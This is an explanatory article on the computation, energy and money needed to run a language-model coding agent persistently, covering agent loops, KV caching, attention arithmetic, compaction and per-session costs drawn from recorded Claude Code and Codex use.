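# Compute requirements for turning a language model into a persistent agent that acts, receives feedback and updates its behaviour

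## What turns a language model into a persistent agent?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. An AI agent combines the same kind of model with a second program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it selects and feeds the results back to it. Writing and repairing software is among the most common uses of agents so far.

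A persistent agent is supposed to keep doing this for days or months and, in the more ambitious version, improve at it. The computation required depends partly on what "persistent" means, because keeping a file of notes and retraining a model take very different amounts.

### One call, then many

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes before anyone uses the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single call to the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the input text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of one. The model computes new tokens from these one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Everything the model reads before it answers is its context, and each model has a limit on the total number of input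 and output tokens in one call.

A call to a language model does not change its weights, and the model keeps no record of it. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because a program sends it again with each new message. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the manual for developers who call Claude from their own programs, a first call containing a greeting uses 12 input tokens, and a second containing the greeting, Claude's reply and a new question uses 30. Developers can write the earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from them. Anthropic is also testing an option in which its servers store the conversation and the developer sends only what is new, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

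The harness is the program that does the resending. It also gives the model access to files and a command line, checks permissions, loads stored notes and runs the loop. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

If a developer types "fix the failing login test", the harness first assembles a context from general instructions, a list of available tools, the folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, last, the developer's request. The model outputs a tool call to run the test, written as text in a fixed format. The harness runs the test, appends the command and the resulting error message to the context, and calls the model again with the longer text. The second output is a tool call to read the file named in the error message, the third edits the code, and the fourth runs the test again. If the test passes, the fifth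 output may contain only a message to the developer explaining the change. Because there is no tool call, the harness stops and returns control to the developer. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a slightly longer example, in which the agent also has to fix a problem found by a style checker and test again.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, supply names for the parts. A step is one model call together with the tool calls it produces, so the login repair took five steps. The whole repair is one request. A session is a series of requests that share one accumulating context: if the developer next asks for a new command-line option, the model still has the login file and the error message in front of it. (OpenAI's own words for a request and a session are "turn" and "thread".)

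In real use, the number of steps a request takes varies widely. Zhu and colleagues recorded 4,265 sessions by 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median request needed only two tool calls, and one in a hundred needed 113 or more. Most steps in these sessions followed from a tool's result rather than a person's message. The recordings come from the researchers' own daily work, so other kinds of work may differ.

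The login repair involves a small amount of learning. The error message in the first step determined which file the model requested in the second. This feedback changed the model's behaviour by adding text to its context, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and by default it lasts as long as the context does.

### Three meanings of persistence

People call an agent persistent for at least three reasons. It may keep state, so that information saved in one call is available to a later one. It may keep running, so that the next call comes without a person asking for it. Or its behaviour may improve with experience. Descriptions of future agents often combine these properties, but existing products have them separately.

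| Case | State survives | Runs without a person | Improves with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with saved notes | Yes | No | Only if the notes help |
| Script that calls a model every hour | No, unless it saves its results | Yes | No |
| Coding session resumed after a day | Yes | No | Within that session |
| Product that retrains its shared model on users' reactions | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | For all users, if the training works |

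The chatbot's notes are ordinary text that the harness inserts into the context when a new conversation begins. A note that the user is vegetarian, for example, will change which restaurants the chatbot suggests. Whether the notes make the chatbot better depends on what they contain, and many trivial notes could make it worse.

The hourly script is almost the reverse. It may check a website every hour for a year and treat the last check exactly like the first. It is autonomous because the computer's clock starts it, but it doesn't run continuously, since it makes a call and then stops. There are also commercial services for long unattended jobs, and Anthropic offers a ready-made harness on its own servers for this purpose, but even there the model computes only while a call is in progress.

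A resumed coding session is the case most likely to be mistaken for a persistent agent. Daniel Vaughan's *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) explains that Codex writes each session to a small database on disk, so a developer can close the program, restart it and continue where they left off. The agent does not run while the program is closed. Even sessions that stay open are mostly idle: 1% of the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded lasted longer than 206 hours, and across all sessions 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for a person. The resumed agent does have the previous day's failed attempts in its context and may avoid repeating them, but this does not help a colleague who starts a new session.

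In the last case, feedback changes the model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model on what users do, such as whether they keep a suggested edit, and Daily Dose of DS reports that a new version can ship as often as every five hours. A user may benefit from another user's feedback on a bug they have never encountered themselves. But this retraining doesn't give the model a record of either user's project, so it still needs that information in its context or in notes.

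So feedback can act in three places, and a little notation from the research literature helps to keep them apart. Write *c* for the context, *a* for the action the model chooses and *o* for what the harness observes afterwards. The loop is then

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁),

which just means that the next context is the old one with the latest action and its result added at the end. The choice of action depends on the context *c* and on the weights, for which the usual letter is θ. Feedback can enter *c* directly, as the error message did. It can go into a store outside the model, from which the harness later copies it into some future *c*. Or a training process can use it to change θ.

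People can also write the stored notes. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends that developers write down their manual checks in a file, so that Claude can perform them itself the next time. The developers' experience then changes what Claude does without any change to the model.

### From ReAct to today's coding agents

The loop predates the products, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) ran it on Google's PaLM-540B without changing the model's weights. The model was given between one and six worked examples and could mix "thoughts", which are text with no effect on the outside world, with actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this approach scored 34 percentage points higher than systems that had learned from thousands of training tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the margin was 10 points.

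On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, however, the agent answered 27.4% correctly, while the same model reasoning step by step without tools answered 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning; the agent often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They stopped the agent after seven steps on these questions because further steps did not help.

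*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added the store of notes. After a failed attempt, another model call wrote a short account of what had gone wrong. The harness then reset the environment and let the agent try again with this account in its context. Over twelve rounds, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, whereas an agent retrying without notes stopped improving after six or seven. In a comparison that bears on the difference between keeping state and improving, giving the agent a written reflection along with the raw record of its last attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over giving it the record alone.

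That is decent evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn from its mistakes through text, but only for a narrow kind of learning. The agent repeated the same task in a world reset to its starting state, which an agent with a real customer can rarely do. Shinn and colleagues also usually kept no more than three notes, because models at the time could read so little text at once.

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which brought the loop to the general public. It divided a user's goal into sub-tasks and repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to work through them. Many people expected a lot from this. A forum post from that spring, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, called the existing programs limited and error-prone but predicted that such programs would very probably make the models they used far more capable.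 It also predicted that the internet would be full of working bots within a year.

Some of the people who replied had tried it. One found that the agents wandered off task even when they only had to write blog posts from a list, and concluded that in an ordinary chat the user's constant small corrections did more to keep the model on track than people had noticed. Another argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the world, a crude wrapper should be enough to show it, so the failure was evidence against the whole approach and not just Auto-GPT's code. A third disagreed, having run Dungeons & Dragons games on a chatbot and found that some arrangements worked far better than others. Just asking for a summary when the conversation filled up, and starting again from that summary, had helped a lot.

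More careful tests mostly supported those who had been disappointed. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them twelve practical tasks; the agents completed only the easiest. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, got significantly better results from Auto-GPT-style agents when they added suggestions from a smaller, specially trained model, which suggests that the wrapper was not sufficient by itself. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the original ReAct result. It attributed the success on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found that changes as slight as substituting synonyms could hurt performance.

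The loop has hardly changed since then. The program that Kinniment and colleagues describe sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, executes the action the model outputs and appends the outcome to the prompt. Bolin describes the same loop in 2026. The context, however, has become much longer. The simplest of the 2023 agents dropped its earliest actions from the prompt when the context was full. In the recordings of Zhu and colleagues, the median Claude step starts with about 126,000 tokens of accumulated context. When a session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction and is roughly what the Dungeons & Dragons player did.

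Early agents relied on prompts, but developers such as Cursor now also train models for the loop itself. In 2022, Yao and colleagues trained a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights on 3,000 successful runs, and it outperformed every prompting method they tried on the version with 62 billion. The sceptic who said the wrapper's details shouldn't matter much was probably right that the weakness lay in the model, but wrong to expect it to remain there. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harnesses, since both changed together.

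### Three costs

Each of the three meanings of persistence has its own compute requirement. The first is the compute needed to act. Every step requires a model call and whatever computation the tool needs, and an agent that runs all day just takes more steps. The hourly script needs almost no other compute.

The second is for keeping state. A session's log takes up very little disk space, but the model must read the log to use it. When the developer comes back in the morning, either the model processes yesterday's text again from the beginning, or the provider has stored the intermediate results of the first reading (the KV cache) overnight.

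Learning is the third use of compute, and when that compute is needed depends on how the agent learns. Writing a note takes one short model call, but the note adds text for the model to process at every later step that includes it, which increases the compute used for acting. Changing the weights requires a training run at the start but doesn't lengthen the context.

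## How much computation does one step of the loop take?

The amount of computation a tool uses in one step depends on the tool, since running a large test suite takes much more than reading a short file. The amount the model uses can be calculated with simple arithmetic from a few of the model's dimensions and the number of tokens in its context.

### Two kinds of arithmetic

Engineers count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by several large tables of weights, also called parameters. Every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the usual rule of about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

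Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain hundreds of alternative blocks of weights, and a routing step picks a handful of them for each token. Only the weights a token uses, called active parameters, count towards the rule of two FLOP per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so each token takes about 26 billion FLOP instead of the 568 billion it would take if every parameter were active.

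The rule leaves out attention, the operation through which a token draws on the tokens before it. In every layer, the model computes three more lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of every earlier token, which gives each of them a relevance score, and then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. The scoring costs 2 FLOP per earlier token for each number in the width, and the adding up costs the same again. For the whole model,

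FLOP per token ≈ 2*N* + 4*LdC*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *L* the number of layers, *d* the width and *C* the number of tokens in the context. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derive both terms by going through a layer one multiplication at a time. They ignore a few small operations, and they assume ordinary attention, in which every token looks at all the earlier ones.

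The parameter term, 2*N*, is the same for every token, while the attention term grows with the context and equals the parameter term when *C* = *N*/(2*Ld*). Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) is a convenient example because its design is simple and its dimensions are public. It has 70 billion parameters, all active, in 80 layers with a width of 8,192, so its attention term overtakes its parameter term at about 53,000 tokens. Most chatbot conversations are much shorter than that, but a coding agent can easily work with longer contexts all day.

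A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same however much text comes later. The software that runs the model therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, and doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. The size of the cache is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 counts keys and values, since the cache holds both. A head is a slice of the attention calculation that works on its own part of the list. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about a third of a megabyte.

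### Why output is slower than input

Under the formula, an output token takes about as much arithmetic as an input token at the same position. Generating output still takes far longer than processing input, because the two put different demands on the chip.

During prefill, the model processes the input tokens in parallel, since they are all available at the start. During decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. In both phases, the chip must fetch the weights from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it can multiply by them.

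Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used in many of the measurements below, can perform at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from HBM. It can therefore do almost 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. In decode, the chip does only 2 FLOP with each two-byte weight it reads, or one FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. If the chip prefills 875 tokens together, it reads each weight once and uses it 875 times, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

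The usual remedy for slow decoding is batching, in which the chip generates the next token for several sessions at once and reads the weights once for all of them. Batching doesn't reduce the amount of KV cache read per token, because each session has its own cache. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention performs only 8 FLOP per byte of cache read, regardless of batch size or context length.

Suppose four H100s, with 320 GB of memory between them, run a model for sessions with 119,000 tokens of context. The weights take up 140 GB and each session's cache takes up 39 GB. To produce one token for one session, the chips read all 179 GB, which takes at least 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Running four sessions at once, the most that fit in memory, reduces the reading to 74 GB per token because the sessions share each read of the weights.

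Another remedy is speculative decoding. A small extra module predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, processing them in parallel much as it does in prefill. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its September model, describes such a module, which adjusts how many predictions to check according to its confidence in them.

### The arithmetic of a typical step

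In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the medians per step were about 119,000 tokens already in the cache, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. These are separate medians, so there may be no step with all three values, but they give a reasonable picture of the proportions.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the parameter term is 140 billion FLOP per token. With 119,000 tokens of context, the attention term is 4 × 80 × 8,192 × 119,000, or about 312 billion FLOP, more than twice as much. Prefilling the 875 new tokens takes about 396 trillion FLOP and decoding the 214 output tokens about 97 trillion, so the step takes just under 500 trillion FLOP. At peak speed, the four H100s would finish the prefill in a tenth of a second. Decoding would take almost three seconds if they served no other session, even though it is only a fifth of the arithmetic.

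The average step takes much more computation than this median one. Across all the recordings, a step had about 6,550 new input tokens on average, and over 70% of all new tokens came from the few steps that added 10,000 or more. Many of these were the first step of a session, or steps for which the provider no longer had the cache and the model had to process its whole input again.

Llama's attention is expensive because every token looks at every earlier token in full. Developers of newer models have worked hard to avoid this, and DeepSeek has published enough detail to repeat the calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the model:

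- In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A small indexer then scores all the merged entries cheaply, and the expensive part of attention uses only the best 512 of them (1,024 in the larger Pro version).
- In heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and looks at all of the results.

Both kinds also look at the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most.

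At 119,000 tokens, the indexer in each of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 21 sparse layers scores about 29,750 merged entries, and each of the 20 heavily compressed layers attends to about 930 entries. With the published head sizes, this gives an attention term of about 15 billion FLOP per token. Two thirds of that goes into the indexer, so finding the relevant passages takes more arithmetic than using them, although the indexer works with 4-bit numbers, which take far fewer resources to process. Full attention with the same heads would take about 670 billion FLOP per token.

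| One step at 119,000 tokens of context | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term per token | 140 billion FLOP | 26 billion FLOP |
| Attention term per token | 312 billion FLOP | 15 billion FLOP |
| Whole step | 494 trillion FLOP | 44 trillion FLOP |
| KV cache | 39 GB | 0.42 GB |

Some of the elevenfold difference in arithmetic comes from DeepSeek's smaller number of active parameters. The difference in the cache, more than ninetyfold, comes from the attention design and from storing most of the numbers in one byte instead of two. All 284 billion of DeepSeek's parameters have to be in memory because any token may use them, and even with most of them stored at four bits, they take up about as much space as Llama's 70 billion at sixteen. But the memory left over on the four H100s would hold the caches of several hundred DeepSeek sessions, compared with four for Llama.

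*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) calculates that the cache for 32 sequences of 64,000 tokens takes 14.6 GB, or about 7,000 bytes per token. This is twice what DeepSeek's own figures imply, because the calculation assumes two bytes for every number.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further, to 890 bytes per token, or 0.11 GB for the typical step, by sharing one set of cache entries among several layers and storing the entries as 4-bit numbers. The upper half of its layers takes its keys and values from the output of the lower half, so most input tokens can skip the upper half's computation. A token uses 8 billion parameters in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which makes the parameter term for the whole step about 21 trillion FLOP. DeepSeek has not published the attention term separately, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that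 the arithmetic for an output token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. That figure counts 8-bit operations as half a FLOP and 4-bit operations as a quarter.

All of this comes from DeepSeek itself, as does the claim that the compression reduces accuracy very little. But DeepSeek has released the weights of both models, so others can check.

### What prefix caching saves

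The step above started with 119,000 tokens already in the KV cache. This assumes prefix caching, in which the server keeps the cache after each answer so that the model prefills only what the harness has added since. The simplest way to serve the model would be to discard the cache and read the whole context again at every step.

Without it, the typical step would process 120,089 tokens instead of 1,089, about 110 times as many. For input tokens alone, the ratio of the medians is 137. *TokTier* (2026) calculates the input ratio for each recorded step, which avoids combining separate medians, and finds a median of 155 for Claude Code and 119 for Codex. The ratio was 768 or more in one step out of ten.

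Caching reduces arithmetic by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of tokens processed. This is because the new tokens come at the end of the context and attend to everything before them, which takes more computation than attention for the earlier, cached tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the uncached step takes about 36 quadrillion FLOP, 72 times as much as the cached one. At peak speed, the four H100s would need nine seconds to process the context before producing the first word without caching, compared with a tenth of a second with it.

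Over a session the difference grows. In the recordings, the context grew by roughly 1,800 tokens in a step that added to it. If an agent starts from nothing and takes 100 such steps, it ends with 180,000 tokens of context. With caching, the model processes each of them about once. Without caching, it processes 1,800 tokens at the first step, 3,600 at the second and so on, and the total is

1,800 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 9.1 million tokens.

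Without prefix caching, an agent that stops after 50 steps processes 2.3 million tokens. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a session twice as long requires four times as many tokens. A long-running agent would soon spend nearly all its computation reprocessing its own history. Compaction interrupts this growth, but the model then has to prefill the summary because its tokens are new.

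A token's cached keys and values depend on everything before it, so if the harness changes a single word near the top of the context, the model must recompute everything from that word onwards. Harnesses therefore have good reason to append new material at the end and leave the earlier text unchanged, even when some of it is out of date.

In practice, caching works well for coding agents. Of the 54.9 billion input tokens in the recordings of Zhu and colleagues, 95.7% came from the cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of 15.3 billion input tokens in Claude Code traffic were cache reads, at an average of about 480,000 tokens per request. In the same study, the share was 86.4% for GLM, an open model running on the company's own machines. Most of the cache misses in Zhu and colleagues' recordings came after the provider deleted the cache while the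 developer paused to read or type.

Even when a cache read succeeds, the model may process some tokens twice. Decoding already produces keys and values for the model's output, and these could go straight into the stored cache. But Zhu and colleagues found that with Claude and GPT-5.5, the output was mostly treated as new input at the next step, so the model evidently processed it again. They suspect that providers run prefill and decode on separate machines and find it simpler to let only the prefill machines write to the shared cache. The repeated computation is small for an output of 214 tokens.

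### What it costs in energy

An agent's step can keep a chip busy with arithmetic or with moving data, so neither FLOP nor bytes alone is a good measure of the resources it uses. Energy combines the two. Several groups published energy models in 2026, and two are especially useful here because one includes caching and the other includes measurements at very long contexts.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues wanted a formula that would work for a model nobody had measured yet. They used measurements of 13 models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, each running on a single H100, with 49 combinations of input and output length between 64 and 4,096 tokens. They then simplified the full count of arithmetic and memory operations until four fitted constants were left. They call the result the SIMPLE law:

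*E* = θ₁*d*²*L* · *I* + θ₂*dLR* · (*IO* + *O*²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃*dL*) · *O*

*I* and *O* are the numbers of input and output tokens, *R* is the number of KV heads divided by the number of query heads, and the θs are constants. The θ₁ term is the energy for prefill. The θ₂ term is the energy for reading the KV cache, which happens for every output token, so it depends on *I* × *O*. The last term is a fixed amount of energy per output token.

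The law's predictions are off by 12% on average, or 13% for a model left out of the fitting. The group's earlier formula, SweetSpot, is off by less than 2%, but it needs a separate fit for every model. Two rival formulas that cover many models, by Vartziotis and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, are off by 38% and 41%. The rivals were at some disadvantage because the data came from the SweetSpot project and Zhan's formula was originally meant for models that also process images.

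The group then applied the law to a coding agent. A study of GitHub Copilot's production traffic, which they cite, found that the median agent request (a single model call, in this case) had 68,000 tokens of context, of which 63,000, or about 93%, came from the cache, and 247 tokens of output. In ordinary conversation, the median input was between 750 and 1,050 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model above, the law gives the following energy in joules:

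| | 5,000 tokens of input | 68,000 tokens, no caching | 68,000 tokens, 63,000 cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 | 1,208 | 89 |
| Reading the KV cache | 43 | 574 | 574 |
| Fixed cost of output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 138 | 1,788 | 669 |

Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy but only 63% of the total. To produce each of the 247 output tokens, the chip still has to read the keys and values of all 68,000 tokens, whether they were just computed or came from the cache. Reading them accounts for 86% of the remaining energy. The cached request uses almost five times as much energy as a request with only the 5,000 new tokens, and each additional output token takes 2.35 joules instead of 0.20.

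These numbers are uncertain because 68,000 tokens is more than sixteen times the longest input in the measurements. The energy estimate for reading the cache is probably about right. This model's cache for 68,000 tokens is 8.9 GB, which an H100 takes 2.7 milliseconds to read. At its rated maximum of 700 watts, the H100 uses 1.9 joules in that time, not far from the 2.3 joules calculated from the law.

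The prefill part of the law is more doubtful. It grows linearly with input length because the group dropped the attention term, which grows with the square of the length. That is a sensible simplification for inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, where attention is at most about 6% of this model's prefill arithmetic, but at 68,000 tokens attention is more than half. Caching doesn't fully remove the error. The law gives 89 joules for the 5,000 new tokens whether they stand alone or follow 63,000 others, but attending to those earlier tokens nearly triples the arithmetic. The true figures for both long requests are therefore likely to be higher than the table shows.

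Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured the range that is missing. They ran Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters, on two or four Nvidia chips with inputs from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and outputs from 500 to 2,000. Every prompt began with a random number, so that the software could never reuse a cache and had to do the full prefill each time. They repeated each combination 80 times, recorded the power draw of the chips and fitted a curve. For two H200s (a version of the H100 with more and faster memory) serving one request at a time, the energy in watt-hours was

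*E* = 0.077 + 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ *I* + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ *I*² + 5.67 × 10⁻⁴ *O* + 8.59 × 10⁻⁹ *IO*.

The SIMPLE law leaves out the *I*² term, which overtakes the linear input term at about 35,000 tokens and is more than three times as large at 119,875 tokens. When the group timed Mistral's commercial service from outside, the squared term in the response times was within 2% of the one on their own machines. This is decent evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to their set-up, though they could not see what hardware Mistral was using.

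For the typical coding step, this formula gives about 2.3 watt-hours without caching, more than 80% of it for prefill. Krupp and colleagues did not measure cached requests, but subtracting the prefill energy of the first 119,000 tokens gives an estimate of about 0.44 watt-hours with caching. The step's output of 214 tokens is also somewhat shorter than any they tested. On this estimate, caching saves about 80% of the energy, more than in the Copilot example because the longer context makes the squared term larger. The energy saving is still much smaller than the 99% saving in tokens.

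The energy figures from the two formulas can't be compared directly, because Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues had the H100 process up to 1,024 requests together, while the figures above from Krupp and colleagues are for one request at a time. Processing requests together spreads the energy used to read the weights across them. Both formulas count only the energy used by the AI chips, not by the rest of the server or the cooling.

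### The cost that remains with a full cache

A long context therefore uses more resources at every step, even if the cache never misses. The new input tokens have to attend to the old ones, the chip has to read the cache for each output token, and the cache takes up memory that other sessions could use.

Users may notice some of this as delay. In the recordings of Zhu and colleagues, Codex produced about 74 tokens per second with a context of around 12,000 tokens and 55 with around 185,000, while the time before the first token rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. Claude slowed noticeably only for the longest contexts. Speeds varied so much at any given length that other things must matter too, such as how busy the servers were.

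Long outputs increase the amount the model has to read for each new token, because every output token adds to the cache. This matters for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues combined their law with published test results for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. When the model wrote four times as much on a set of competition mathematics problems, about 8,100 tokens instead of 2,000, its accuracy rose from 2% to 44% and the estimated energy per problem rose more than tenfold. The extra energy may well be worthwhile for an agent if the longer reasoning prevents a few wrong steps.

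Even with caching, the compute for a session grows faster than its length, because each new token attends to all the old ones. The parameter term grows in proportion to length, since the model processes each token about once. The attention term adds up to 2*LdC*² over a session that reaches *C* tokens, so doubling the session's length quadruples the attention compute. Without caching, doubling the length would multiply the attention compute by eight, because the model would reprocess the whole context at every step.

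Compressed attention reduces this remainder. The indexer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scans the whole context, so its work grows with context length, but with a far smaller constant factor. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, the model needs 10% of the arithmetic per token and 7% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The larger Pro version needs 27% and 10%. It is less clear how much this lowers energy use, because the SIMPLE law covers only models with ordinary attention and no experts, and Krupp and colleagues warn that their squared term may look different with other kinds of attention.

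## What does a whole task, or a day of continuous running, cost?

Claude Code and Codex log how many tokens of each kind every step uses. Zhu and colleagues priced everything their 43 developers did by multiplying these counts by the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for outside developers. The 357,000 steps came to $40,431, and the cost was spread very unevenly.

| | Mean | Median | 99th percentile |
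|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $178 |
| Request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $9.33 |
| Step | $0.11 | $0.07 | $0.72 |

The mean session cost 16 times as much as the median one because a few sessions were very long. At least half of the sessions contained a single request, while one in a hundred contained 137 or more. A persistent agent would resemble those long sessions much more than the median one.

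### Why reading costs more than writing

Providers charge separate rates for new input, cached input and output. For Claude Opus 4.7, the most used Claude model in the recordings, a million tokens cost $6.25 as new input written to the cache, $0.50 as input read from the cache and $25 as output. An output token is 50 times as expensive as a cached one, but the recordings contain 281 cached tokens for every output token.

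At these rates, the typical coding step costs about 6 cents for its 119,000 cached tokens, half a cent for new input and half a cent for output. Across all sessions, cached input made up 59.5% of the total cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. New input makes up a larger share of the total than of the typical step because a few steps add tens of thousands of tokens at once.

The customer pays for each cached token again at every step. If the context grows by 1,800 tokens per step, cached input costs about $4.50 over the first 100 steps of a session and about $18 over the first 200. So even with prefix caching, the cost of cached input grows with the square of the session's length.

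The charge for reading the context is also the same however little the model writes. Codex has a tool for checking on a command that is still running, and a call to it takes only about 40 tokens of output. At GPT-5.5's price, those tokens cost a tenth of a cent, but reading a typical Codex context to produce them costs almost 6 cents. Checking once a minute for an hour would cost about $3.50. Zhu and colleagues suggest getting models to make more tool calls per step, since the average is only 1.2 and several calls could share one reading of the context.

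### Compaction and pauses

Compaction stops the context from growing indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues counted a compaction when the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens from near its peak and did not soon recover. Just under 10% of sessions had at least one, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Compaction was more common in Codex (18.4% of sessions) than in Claude Code (4.5%), probably because Codex contexts rarely exceeded 231,000 tokens while the longest Claude contexts passed 900,000. In 86.5% of compactions, the agent was in the middle of a request, so the summary had to cover unfinished work.

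Compaction makes a long session much cheaper. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each adding 1,800 tokens, at the Opus prices above. Cached input would cost about $450 if the context could grow without limit. It would cost about $230 if the harness compacted at a million tokens and continued from a 10,000-token summary, and about $60 if it compacted at 230,000 tokens. Writing and reading the eight summaries in the last case adds $3 or $4. With compaction, the cost of a long session is roughly proportional to its length, and the cost of each step depends on the average context size. But summaries leave things out, so an agent that has lost the contents of a file may have to open it again or, worse, may not realise that it needs to.

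Pauses add to the bill because caches expire. In the recordings, cache misses started to appear after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. After a miss, rereading 119,000 tokens of context costs 74 cents instead of 6, because the provider charges for all of it as new input. Tool results usually arrive soon enough to avoid this. In steps that followed a tool result, 97.5% of the input came from the cache, compared with 84.4% in steps that followed a message from a person. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping every cache through the developers' pauses would have removed up to 46% of the new input tokens, but at most 12.8% of the bill.

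Providers could keep caches for longer if they had enough storage. In a simulation based on the recorded pauses, extending the limit from five minutes to an hour raised the hit rate from about 94% to 98.6%, but the provider had to store about 2.7 times as much cache for idle sessions. Anthropic lets its customers choose between these two limits. It adds 25% to the price of new input for five minutes of storage and 100% for an hour, according to a price list from DoiT (2026), a company that advises businesses on cloud spending.

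A harness can also keep a cache alive by sending a very short request every few minutes. Each request costs about 6 cents in the example, so after nearly an hour it would have been cheaper to let the cache expire. A long history can be expensive for an agent that wakes on a timer. If the hourly script described at the start carried 119,000 tokens of context and used five-minute cache storage, just reprocessing that context would cost about $18 a day.

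### A day without stopping

The average request took 4.3 minutes from the developer's message to the agent's final answer. An agent that started each new request as soon as it finished the last would complete about 14 an hour. At $1.01 per request, that is $14 an hour, or roughly $340 a day. Dividing the whole bill by the 2,783 hours the agents spent working gives nearly the same result, $14.50 an hour. In a day of continuous running, an agent would take about 3,000 steps, read some 470 million tokens, mostly from the cache, and write 1.6 million.

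Tools took up about 60% of those working hours. If the tools responded instantly and the agent used the time to take more steps, the price would rise to about $35 an hour, or $850 a day. An hour of an agent's time is a rather poor unit of work because a slow test suite makes the agent look cheaper. Avoiding the cache misses from human pauses would lower the daily price from $340 to about $300 at best.

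The $340 includes unsuccessful requests, but not the computers that run the tools or the time people spend checking the results. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and tries again after each failure, the expected price of one success is the price of an attempt divided by *p*. Success rates may be lower without supervision, because the developers in the recordings could correct the agent every few minutes.

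List prices are also a poor guide to what it costs to run the models. The developers may not have paid list prices, since both companies also sell flat-rate monthly subscriptions. A provider's price may include profit and money for training the next model, or the provider may be selling at a loss to attract customers. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced immediate price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and 20% for the larger Terra. OpenAI said its engineers had made the models more efficient to run, but an outsider can't tell how much of the 80% cut reflects lower costs. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge half price for work submitted in batches, where the customer agrees to wait for the answers. An agent can rarely use this discount because each step depends on the result of the one before.

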